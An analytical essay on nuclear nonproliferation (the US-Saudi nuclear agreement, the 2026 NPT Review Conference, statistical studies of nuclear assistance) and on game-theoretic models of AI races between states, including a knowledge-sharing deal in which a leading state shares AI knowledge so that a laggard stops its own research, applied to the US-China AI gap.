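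A bilateral safeguards agreement replaces the Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors could visit "covered sites", where the United States and Saudi Arabia cooperate, at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there. The ordinary treaty safeguards would still apply to declared material elsewhere. But the association finds no right to visit undeclared places, so the agreement is more useful for detecting diversion from an American-supplied plant than for finding a secret Saudi one.

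Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, says the deal meets the highest nonproliferation standards. The deal's defenders add that Russia or China would otherwise supply Saudi Arabia with fewer conditions. The association doubts this, because neither country has yet sold Saudi Arabia enrichment technology, and Russia makes money from long fuel contracts that a customer with its own enrichment plant would not need. The United States also has a clear commercial interest in the deal, which runs for 30 years. The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reports that it provides for Westinghouse reactors worth tens of billions of dollars.

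President Trump has described two conditions that are not in the agreement his administration sent to Congress on 24 August. In a post quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal*, he wrote that "there will be no enrichment of material". He also said the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The agreement takes effect after 90 days of continuous congressional session unless Congress blocks it.

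In October, Democratic senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution to do that. Markey said the agreement was about "megatons and not megawatts". At the start of December the senators expected a vote within days, though the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers while Republicans still controlled them. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, predicted that the agreement would come into force later that month, but that the new Congress, with Democratic majorities, could still make it hard to carry out.

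Saudi Arabia held out longer than the Emirates, threatened to get a nuclear bomb if Iran did, and got better terms for a promise it had already made. The threat may not be why it got them, given how much Washington wanted the sales, but other governments can see the result. The Emirates' agreement entitles them to reopen talks if the United States gives another non-nuclear state in the Middle East more favourable terms.

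### The 2026 Review Conference

Two months before the Saudi signing, the treaty's members had met in New York to review how it was working. The conference ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and ended without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put his last draft to a decision.

The immediate dispute was over a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it, according to diplomats quoted in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Iran objected to the sentence and to the removal of language condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

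By then little about disarmament was left in the draft. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five weapon states, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the points removed or weakened between the first draft and the last included the urgency of disarmament, criticism of growing arsenals, pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, a halt to producing fissile material, and a successor to New START. That treaty, the last one limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. The final draft still urged the weapon states to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, despite American efforts to remove that passage.

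Non-nuclear states had also hoped to question each of the five nuclear-weapon states about its disarmament record. An earlier draft gave each of the five a session of open discussion at every review conference, with questions submitted beforehand. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the final version limited these sessions to the next review cycle, dropped the word "interactive" and made them private. This weaker proposal failed with the rest of the draft, so there is still almost no check on compliance with Article VI.

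Members agreed that they have a right to peaceful use but disagreed about what it covers. In a committee debate transcribed by the United Nations (2026), Britain denied that Article IV gives anyone a separate right to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. China called for an end to "excessively restrictive" export controls. Cameroon said any limit on the right should be justified under the treaty and reviewed regularly by all members. Canada and Norway replied that export controls make trade possible because they give suppliers confidence. The treaty text doesn't settle what the right covers, because it protects the "production" of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes but mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing.

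In its closing statement, which Rauf quotes, the United States said, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty." Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the weapon states were wrong to assume other states would keep their commitments even if the weapon states did not disarm. Most have kept them so far. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and no other state has left. The next review conference is due in 2031.

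## What statistical studies say about nuclear help and restraint

India made its first bomb with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, while cheap American fuel helped persuade Sweden not to build one. Examples like these can support either side of the argument. Political scientists have tried to find better evidence by comparing countries with and without nuclear help, using data on every country in every year. They have reached conflicting results, largely because they count different things as help.

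### Counting agreements

The broadest measure of nuclear help is the number of agreements a country has signed. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to transfer nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely both to start and to finish a weapons programme, especially if they faced a security threat. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

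Civilian nuclear help makes a bomb cheaper to build, because a country that already has nuclear engineers and a working reactor has less left to pay for. This may make no difference for years. But if a neighbour becomes dangerous, a government that would never have started a weapons programme from scratch may be tempted to build a bomb.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern in some of the IAEA's own help. In a 2014 study, they linked weapons programmes to the agency's technical aid on the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel (cited in Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*).

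### Counting only sensitive help

Signing an agreement may lead to a great deal of help or to none. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) used a much narrower measure, counting help as sensitive only if it involved designing or building nuclear weapons, supplying a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or building enrichment or reprocessing plants that could make such material. All other help, including reactors, uranium mining and scientific exchanges, counted as ordinary.

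Twelve countries received sensitive help between 1945 and 2000: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had the bomb by 2000, and North Korea tested one in 2006. Of the roughly 140 other countries in the data, six got the bomb.

Kroenig compared how quickly countries acquired nuclear weapons, using a method from medical research for comparing how long patients survive. He allowed for income, industrial capacity, military rivalries, nuclear-armed allies, democracy and trade. Sensitive nuclear help raised the risk of getting a bomb by 711 per cent, or to about eight times the risk without it. Among countries that already had weapons programmes, such help made the risk a little over four times as high.

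Sensitive help can save a country years of failure. Iraq tried several enrichment methods in the 1980s before settling on one, while Pakistan had Chinese technicians who stayed until its enrichment plant was fully working. Such help can also bring a country close to a bomb before other governments organise pressure against it. Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, doubts that help is so powerful, because designs and parts cannot replace the practical knowledge gained by running a programme. That may be one reason most of the twelve countries still have no bomb.

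The estimate of an eightfold risk is very uncertain. Kroenig's standard error implies a 95 per cent range from a little over twice the risk to about 28 times. The result remains statistically significant if any one of China, Israel and Pakistan is left out, but not if any two are. Kroenig acknowledges this, and points out that only one successful recipient would then remain.

Kroenig's measure also treats very different amounts of help as equal. It counts Israel, which got a reprocessing plant and a weapon design from France, the same as Egypt, which got French help with reprocessing. Yet in his case studies, Kroenig presents Egypt as a country that failed because it could not find a supplier.

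Kroenig's result would be stronger if it included two cases whose omission is questionable. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in a review that Kroenig's definition leaves out Britain's part in the Manhattan Project, although the United States essentially accepted that it would lead to a British bomb. The list also omits India, although its reprocessing plant drew on American designs. Adding both would raise the share of recipients that had the bomb by 2000 from three of twelve to five of fourteen.

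### Whether ordinary help matters

If only sensitive help is dangerous, a supplier can sell reactors and withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology, which is roughly what the Nuclear Suppliers Group has tried to do since the 1970s. If Fuhrmann is right, that policy leaves much of the risk unaddressed.

In *Correspondence*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article, and Fuhrmann replied. The critics' best evidence is a test in Kroenig's own study. In every version of the model, countries that had received foreign help building research or power reactors were less likely to get a bomb, though only some of these results were statistically significant. Kroenig also cites a fairly wide scientific consensus that enrichment and similar plants pose a direct danger, while other civilian technology is relatively resistant to military use.

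Fuhrmann rejects that division and says that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. In his 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, he separated the agreements by type and found that those on nuclear power were linked to a higher chance of seeking weapons. So the link he had found did not come only from sensitive transfers.

The Indian case favours Fuhrmann, since the CIRUS reactor counts as ordinary help under Kroenig's definition. But India also needed its reprocessing plant, so the case gives some support to the view that such plants are more dangerous to share. Kroenig admits that the line between the two kinds of help is often unclear.

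### What happens when a country builds power reactors

Miller asked whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek or get the bomb, a narrower question than Fuhrmann's. He counted a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor running or under construction, but not if it had only research reactors. His yearly data on the start of weapons programmes run from 1954, when the first power reactor was connected to a grid, to 2000.

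| | Energy programme | No energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Chance of facing US sanctions in a given year of seeking weapons | 29% | 8.9% |

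The top row shows that countries with reactors were more likely to start a weapons programme, but countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised. Allowing for this reduced the difference to 40 per cent higher odds, which could easily be chance. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Reactors were estimated to lower the odds in seven of Miller's nine models, but their effect was not statistically significant in any of the nine.

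The comparison of bomb completion rates depends on how one classifies North Korea. An international consortium worked on a power reactor there in 2002 and 2003, but stopped before the country's first nuclear test. Miller counts North Korea as having no energy programme. Counting it as having one would give success rates of 50 per cent with an energy programme and 29 per cent without.

Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build. They can also provide an excuse for buying enrichment or reprocessing technology, and create a nuclear bureaucracy that may lobby for weapons. He argues that two political effects roughly offset these.

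A country with reactors attracts attention. Intelligence agencies can watch or infiltrate the foreign firms that supply it, and its plants usually have inspectors. Iraq showed how much easier it could be to hide a weapons programme without a power programme. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and thought Iraq would need a foreign reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq was secretly acquiring enrichment technology instead.

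The intelligence figures are better evidence of suspicion than of early detection. They come from 60 declassified assessments of 15 countries, and the percentages imply that American analysts were right about 37 per cent of the time for countries with energy programmes and 33 per cent for the others. The analysts were much more suspicious of countries with energy programmes but, on this measure, barely better informed about them. Suspicion may be enough to bring pressure on a government, even if some of it is mistaken. The sample may be unrepresentative, since governments choose which documents to release.

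Reactors also give a country more to lose from sanctions. In 2017 thirty-one countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type. Most of the others would have to choose between keeping their foreign suppliers and developing their own fuel industry, which would itself attract suspicion.

Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right about what they measured. Miller lists 24 countries that signed nuclear power agreements in Fuhrmann's data but never began building a power reactor in the period the data covered. Miller's table lists five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) as having sought weapons without an energy programme. Depending on when the country signed, the same weapons programme can therefore count as evidence linking the pursuit of weapons to nuclear help in Fuhrmann's study and to a lack of reactors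 in Miller's. One possible explanation is that an agreement provides some training and know-how, while only a large power industry makes a country dependent enough for its suppliers to restrain it.

### Who asks for help, and who gets it

These comparisons are observational, since countries did not receive reactors at random. A government that wants a bomb may seek more civilian help than one that does not, in which case help and weapons programmes would be correlated even if the help had no effect. Sweden, for example, began its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb, so its interest in weapons came before its reactors.

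Suppliers also choose which countries to help. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that the evidence strongly favoured strategic motives for civilian nuclear cooperation, such as strengthening allies and befriending an enemy's enemies, over concern about the spread of weapons. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* likewise found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most for sensitive help, which suppliers were more likely to give to countries with which they shared an enemy and less likely to give to countries they could dominate militarily. But a country with a powerful enemy has a reason to want the bomb even before it receives help.

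In Kroenig's data, countries that received sensitive help had a long-running rivalry in 76 per cent of the years counted, compared with 27 per cent for other countries, and were much more likely to have the industry needed for a weapons programme. He therefore repeated the comparison using similar countries that had received no such help, and the estimated risk for recipients rose to about thirteen times that of the matched countries. This makes it less likely that rivalry or wealth explains the result, but matching can't adjust for a government's private decision to get a bomb, because the data don't include it.

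Miller tried to reduce the same problem by comparing each year's reactors with weapons programmes that began the following year, so that no programme is counted as the result of reactors that came after it. This does not help if a government planned both a decade earlier.

Selection can also make help look safer than it is. If suppliers refuse reactors to the countries they trust least, the countries that get them will already be less likely to seek weapons. Miller found attempts to stop power reactors in Libya and Iran, both of which already had weapons programmes. Only the attempt in Libya succeeded. He thinks such refusals were too rare to explain his result, but he concedes that countries with reactors may have been less interested in weapons for reasons his models did not capture.

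### Fifteen programmes and a few bombs

The studies contain thousands of observations but very few of the events they try to explain. Miller's data has 6,198 observations, each covering one country in one year. His percentages imply about 15 new weapons programmes, of which four began in countries with energy programmes. If reactors made no difference, one or two would have begun in those countries. If reactors doubled the risk, about three would have. The decisions of one or two governments could therefore change the result from reassuring to alarming, even before adjusting for wealth or rivalry. Without Iran, the unadjusted link between energy programmes and weapons programmes is no longer close to statistical significance.

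Miller acknowledges that a real effect would be hard to detect with so few cases, though he argues that a large effect would probably have produced a large positive estimate. His result is good evidence that power reactors don't usually lead to bombs, but weaker evidence that they add no risk at all.

By 2016, quantitative studies had reported more than thirty apparently significant predictors of the spread of nuclear weapons. With so many predictors tested on so few weapons programmes, some of those links are probably accidental. Checks with other data have given mixed results. Kroenig added his measure of sensitive help to the models in two earlier studies and found the same positive link in each. Miller tried two other lists of weapons programmes and again found no significant effect from power reactors once he allowed for wealth and industry.

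The outcome a study measures also matters. Miller used a list by the political scientist Christopher Way, which separates countries that seriously considered nuclear weapons from those that pursued them by taking important steps, such as a cabinet decision or work on equipment with no other use. By this definition, Sweden considered a bomb but did not pursue one. Kroenig mainly studied whether countries acquired weapons, so a country that tried and failed counts the same as one that never tried, although he reports similar results for the earlier stages. The effect of temptation should be clearest when a government decides to start a programme, while the effect of technical help should be clearest when it tries to finish one.

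A country that never tries to build a bomb may still come much closer to being able to build one. By one count that Miller cites, 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had nuclear energy programmes. A study of whether countries acquire weapons counts all 21 as countries without the bomb, though some could build one fairly quickly.

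A large relative increase in risk can be small in absolute terms. Suppose 100 similar countries each have a 0.2 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, and civilian help would double that chance. The 0.2 per cent is close to Miller's figure for countries without reactors. Suppose also that two in five programmes succeed, which is about the rate since 1954.

| Over 20 years | Without help | With help |
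|---|---|---|
| Countries that start a weapons programme | 4 | 8 |
| Countries that do not | 96 | 92 |
| Countries that get a bomb, on average | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Most recipients of Atoms for Peace help never sought weapons, but the help could still have had a serious effect on the few that did. For example, even if 92 of a supplier's 100 customers never tried to build a bomb, its help could have doubled the number of new nuclear-armed states.

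### Whether help buys abstention

A supplier that wants to exchange civilian nuclear help for abstention from weapons needs to know whether the help persuades countries to abstain, as well as whether it adds risk. Even if help adds no risk overall, it may not have persuaded anyone to give up a bomb. If ten countries would seek weapons without help, and help tempts three others to start but gives three of the original ten a reason to stop, the total is still ten. The total would also be ten if help had changed no country's decision, so the average effect can't show whether help led any country to abstain.

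Kroenig offers the most direct statistical support for the idea that civilian nuclear help can secure restraint. He suggests that countries with foreign-built reactors may have been less likely to get the bomb because the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange of civilian help for abstention was "paying off". In separate tests, treaty members were also less likely to get nuclear weapons. But countries with no interest in a bomb had less reason to refuse the treaty or the safeguards that came with a reactor, so the same pattern could appear even if the treaty and the reactors had no effect.

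A better test would compare countries that were offered help in return for a promise with similar countries that were not, and see which sought weapons. Kroenig and Miller recorded help and reactors, but not what each government promised in return or what it would have done without them.

The better evidence that civilian supply can discourage a country from seeking nuclear weapons comes from individual cases. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about their nuclear programme, most said Taiwan had to accept them. They expected nuclear power to provide half of Taiwan's electricity soon, and the United States controlled the fuel. After North Korea's test in 2006, Japanese nuclear industry officials opposed even considering a bomb, partly because it might disrupt their plans for reprocessing used fuel. Miller presents these as easy cases, since both places were friendly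 with the United States and also relied on it for protection.

Threats to cut off supply worked less well when the recipient saw little to gain by giving in. South Africa's leaders thought sanctions would continue even if they stopped their weapons programme, because other countries also wanted to end apartheid. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other interests seemed more important. South Africa, India and Pakistan all ended up with nuclear weapons.

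US influence as a nuclear supplier has also weakened since the years Miller's main data cover. By 2017, US companies had won export sales for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia had become the dominant exporter. Miller thinks the United States could use trade, aid or security commitments instead, but the bargain would then depend on much more than civilian nuclear help.

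The studies therefore support withholding enrichment and reprocessing technology more strongly than they support the idea that supplying reactors persuades countries not to seek nuclear weapons. They also don't show whether self-restraint by the suppliers would have worked better. Neither Kroenig's nor Miller's main models include the size of the suppliers' own arsenals, so they don't estimate how many countries might have given up the bomb if those arsenals had been smaller.

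## A model in which the leader shares and the laggard stays out

A formal model can show what a government would do if suppliers offered it a different deal, which the statistical studies could not, but only for imaginary governments whose choices and payoffs the modeller has specified. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a state that leads in AI and shares some of its knowledge with a laggard, which stops doing research in return. The leader continues its own research as before. Stafford and Trager interpret the Non-Proliferation Treaty as the same kind of deal. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its publisher, GovAI, lists no later version in *International institutions and agreements*.

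### The rules of the game

Two states play over an unlimited number of periods. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole units, and the leader starts with more. Every period has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, which adds one unit to its stock. It may also cause an accident, which hurts both states.
3. A discovery that extends the leading stock may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. Nobody knows in advance how much knowledge this takes.
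4. The state with more knowledge decides how many of its extra units, if any, to give the other.

"Accident" covers any harm that crosses borders when someone first uses a new design, such as trading software that crashes the markets. The laggard runs no such risk when it uses knowledge the leader shares, because the leader has already tested it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the high-stakes example |
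|---|---|---|
| G | Leader's initial lead, in units of knowledge | 1, 2, 3 or more |
| ν | Chance that a state doing research makes a discovery in a period | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that the next discovery at the frontier is transformative AI | 0.1 |
| φ and λ | Chance that a state's research causes an accident, and the cost of an accident to each state | φ × λ = 0.25 |
| α | Total benefit per period from one unit of knowledge | 0.9 |
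| τ | Winner's benefit in every period after the race | 1 |
| κ | Loser's cost in every period after the race | 4 |
| δ | Discount factor: what a benefit of 1 next period is worth now | 0.95 |

A period of research costs 1, so every other amount is a multiple of that cost.

### What one period is worth

The two states split the benefit of any knowledge they both have, so each gets half of α per unit. The leader gets all of α for each unit that only it has. Suppose α is 0.9, the leader has 10 units and the laggard has 8. Each state gets 0.45 from each of the 8 common units, or 3.6. The leader also gets 0.9 from each of its 2 extra units, for a total of 5.4.

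Research and accidents reduce these amounts. Each state that does research loses 1 from doing it, and causes expected accident damage of 0.25 to itself and 0.25 to the other state.

| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Before costs | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Both do research | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Only the leader does research | 4.15 | 3.35 |

The laggard saves 1.25 a period by staying out, and the leader saves 0.25 because there are fewer accidents. If the leader makes a discovery and gives the laggard one older unit, the stocks rise to 11 and 9, and each state gains 0.45 a period. If the leader gives nothing, it gains 0.9 a period and the laggard gains nothing. Sharing one unit therefore leaves the leader 0.45 worse off in every later period.

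The leader shares because withholding would end the deal and start a race. Under the deal, the leader hands over one older unit after each discovery, so the gap stays at G, and the laggard does no research. If the leader ever makes a discovery and shares nothing, or the laggard ever does research, both states abandon the deal permanently, which game theorists call a grim trigger. The race that follows may be limited, with a state dropping out once it is too far behind, or perpetual, with both continuing until one wins.

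In the high-stakes example, the race would be perpetual. A unit that the laggard discovers for itself brings in 0.45 a period from the next period on, which is worth 8.55 today. A 0.4 chance of discovering one is worth 3.42, well above the 1.25 that research costs, so the laggard would do research even with no hope of reaching transformative AI first.

### Why the gap has to be two

Stafford and Trager report that with these values a deal is possible only if the gap is exactly 2. The laggard defects if the gap is 1, and the leader defects if it is 3 or more. Solving the model with their numbers shows how strongly each state prefers the deal or defection. A positive figure means the state prefers the deal.

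| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from sharing after a discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.3 |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 |

A laggard one unit behind has about a one-in-three chance of winning, which is too high for it to stay out of the race in exchange for the leader's knowledge. When the laggard is three units behind, the leader is safe enough to stop sharing and accept the race. The main result of *The IAEA Solution*, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect, is that when the rewards of winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

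The effect occurs only if the everyday benefits of AI, α, are in a middle range. If α is low enough, a laggard that is far behind gives up with or without a deal, so a large lead prevents a race. If α is too high, both states want the benefits of their own discoveries so much that they can't reach a deal, whatever the gap between them.

Lower stakes can also remove the deal. Stafford and Trager repeat the example with the penalty for losing, κ, cut from 4 to 1. The laggard now has less to fear from losing and would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader also has less to fear and won't share at any gap. At a gap of 1, the leader's gain from sharing falls from +3.3 to −1.2. In this model, a leader shares because it fears losing. Fear of the laggard's accidents can add to that motive, but here it is too small to make the leader share.

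### Sharing knowledge or paying money

The leader could pay the laggard to stay out. A single large payment would not work, because the laggard could take the money and carry on. Regular payments work for some parameter values, including some where sharing knowledge does not, but they have a weakness that sharing avoids.

While the leader shares its benefits, it keeps making discoveries and the laggard makes none, so the gap grows. Suppose a laggard five units behind would give up even without a share. Once the gap reaches five, the leader has no reason to keep sharing. A laggard four units behind knows that the leader's next discovery will end the sharing, so it may start racing while it still has a chance. A leader that expects this won't share at four either. The same argument then applies at three units, and at two, until neither state would agree to the deal at all.

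If the leader shares knowledge instead, the gap stays the same and the laggard can always resume the race, so the leader's reason to keep its word doesn't weaken over time. Stafford and Trager find that if discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off, a sharing deal can last when a payment deal would unravel. When discoveries are slow, even the final stretch of payments may last long enough to satisfy the laggard.

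Payments do have one advantage for anyone who mainly wants to prevent a race, though it does little for the laggard. A laggard that has fallen far behind is less able to start a race after an unexpected crisis.

The laggard therefore has to gain knowledge, not just resources. Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could let the laggard use its technology through an API without revealing how it works, but they do not model this. A laggard with only API access would probably be in much the same position as one that receives only payments, since its own ability to race would not grow and the leader could eventually cut it off.

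### When one state cannot see the other

In the basic model both states see everything. Stafford and Trager also try two versions in which one of them can hide something.

If the laggard can do research in secret, it can cheat by taking the leader's knowledge while trying to overtake the leader. It cannot make much use of its own discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose its research. For some parameter values the laggard would still gain by cheating, so the leader refuses to share. The laggard has no reason to cheat if transformative AI is many periods away, or if accidents are likely or very harmful, because a small chance of winning then doesn't justify the research.

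If the leader can hide its discoveries, the laggard can't demand a unit for each one. Instead, the leader hands over units one at a time on a fixed schedule. The gap between them then grows and shrinks by chance. A run of bad luck can close it completely, leaving the leader with nothing to give, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating. Such a deal can exist, but there is always some chance that it will collapse without anyone having broken it.

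Neither version of the model covers the case where both states hide things, which is more likely between rivals. Stafford and Trager argue that large-scale cheating would be visible anyway, because a state would have to hire people and acquire resources. They also think it matters less if the leader hides progress towards transformative AI, since the laggard has already given up competing for it.

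Hidden progress does more harm when both sides have to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each slow down to let safety research catch up. If a company's new capabilities stay hidden until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so mutual restraint is harder to sustain.

### What protects the laggard afterwards

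The deal halves the expected number of accidents per period, because only one state does research. It does not slow the leader, which has a 4 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.1) of reaching transformative AI in each period and so takes 25 periods on average. Stafford and Trager treat transformative AI as a prize for whoever gets it, with no chance that the winner loses control of it. They expect a leader without a competitor to feel less pressure to cut corners on safety, but their model does not include the leader's choice of whether to do so.

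They do not compare the deal with one in which both states stop, but their numbers allow it. Suppose both gave up research for good and kept the benefits of the knowledge they had. This is how each state would do compared with that freeze, starting from a gap of 2:

| | Race | Sharing deal |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | +24.9 | +37.2 |
| Laggard | −4.7 | −2.4 |

The laggard would prefer a freeze, in which both stop, to the sharing deal. It accepts the deal only because a race would be worse, and the leader gets about 85 per cent of what the two gain by avoiding the race. This preference depends on how much the loser suffers. With κ at 1, the laggard would much prefer the sharing deal to a freeze, but then the leader would not offer it.

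The game ends when a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, and the leader never shares that discovery. If it were the next one, the leader would receive 7.3 a period from then on, and the laggard would lose 0.4 a period. On average, the leader shares nine more units before the game ends. The laggard would then receive 7.65 a period from its knowledge, minus 4 for having lost, which leaves 3.65, almost exactly the 3.6 it started with.

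Nothing in the model protects the laggard after that, because it could enforce the deal only by threatening to race, and the race is over. The model depends on κ being a fixed number that both states know at the start. A real winner could be generous or could use its power to dominate the loser, and the laggard would have to guess which before it signed. If it guesses more pessimistically, with κ at 6 instead of 4, it refuses the deal at a gap of 2, although a deal becomes possible at a gap of 3.

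A promise of good treatment after the race would help only if something outside the model enforced it, such as the laggard's nuclear weapons or its control of some supply the leader needed. Stafford and Trager describe the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case in which the leaders had already won. But in their model sharing stops when the leader wins, while nuclear suppliers went on helping other countries for decades, so the treaty is not much of a guide here.

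The laggard's threat to restart research may also be weaker than in the model, even before the race ends. In the model, a state that has done no research for 20 periods can start again at full strength, but a real programme that had lapsed would take years to rebuild. If the leader knew that, it would have less reason to keep sharing, and the deal could break down in the same way as one based on payments.

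### Whether a closer race is more dangerous

Most models of AI races give some support to the worry that sharing is risky if it lets the laggard catch up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a company that speeds up gets the full improvement in its own chance of winning but bears only part of the danger it adds. The temptation to speed up is usually strongest when a small improvement could decide the race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), states that learn they are close in the race drastically reduce safety to win, while states that learn they are far apart compete less.

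*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for superintelligence. Each of two states either pauses completely or races at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When they are nearly level, both race unless they think losing control would be very harmful. With a larger gap, the leader may pause because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races to try to overtake. If both fear catastrophe enough, they pause out of self-interest and neither has to share anything.

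Fudenberg and Koh also describe a leader that stops on its own. In one equilibrium, it advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and then waits, while the company behind it always races. When the risk of disaster is high enough, both companies racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium. In both models, a leader may restrain itself without getting anything from the laggard. Stafford and Trager exclude this possibility by assuming that the leader's own success poses no danger to it.

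A close race is usually more dangerous, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes an exception. It models states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not take the risk, so the danger rises if it catches up. But if the states are bitter rivals and the laggard is fairly capable, using the technology early is its best chance of winning, and catching up makes it more careful. Helping such a laggard could reduce the risk to everyone, though the leader would lose some of its advantage.

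The deal in *The IAEA Solution* keeps the gap constant, so it should not have either effect. But the amount shared matters. In the high-stakes example, if a leader two units ahead gave away one unit too many, the laggard would be only one unit behind and would rather race.

Closeness creates the opposite problem for a deal that limits both states. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause by a leader and a follower six months behind it. Most of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas spreading, so a follower that secretly broke the pause would slow down as it caught up, and would need 12 months to overtake the leader. The leader would have that long to notice and respond. But both sides' compute doubles every six months during the pause, so after two years a follower that cheated would need only 5.7 months.

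The less time there is, the more monitoring the states need, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the pause's value to them. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months from the start. Similar states therefore find it harder to trust each other in a pause, as they do in a sharing deal.

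The pause would reduce the danger from the leader much more. In Gan's calculations, a 12-month pause by both states, with safety research continuing, cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 per cent to 27 per cent. The inputs come from a scenario rather than measurements, so the size of the drop means little. The chance falls because Gan assumes, as Stafford and Trager do not, that the leader's own frontier system could cause the catastrophe.

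In Gan's model, about 81 per cent of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader without any agreement. Stafford and Trager's model has no such spread. If ideas spread that easily, the leader would have less to offer, because the laggard would be giving up its research in exchange for much that it would get anyway.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind that frontier.

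The gap looks smaller on other measures. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found a difference of only 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That headline went too far, since *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks.

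These results can all be right, because a small difference in scores may take months to close and a model can match its rival on one task but trail on another. They cover only released models, so a company that keeps its best system to itself may be further ahead than they suggest.

The difference in chips is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a key component of AI chips, as China's Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's compute per gigabyte of memory rises from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Huawei's output of compute in 2028 would therefore be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. This compares two chip makers rather than all the compute each country can use. Still, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the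 power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and projects only 141,000 by early 2028.

Applying the sharing model to these figures requires converting months into units of knowledge. In the high-stakes example, the leader makes a discovery every two and a half periods on average, so a gap of 2 represents five periods of work. Transformative AI is expected in 25 periods. A deal is possible when the laggard's delay is about a fifth of the expected time remaining, but not when it is a tenth or three-tenths. If China is seven months behind, a deal would be possible if transformative AI were expected in about three years. If China is four months behind, the figure is 20 months.

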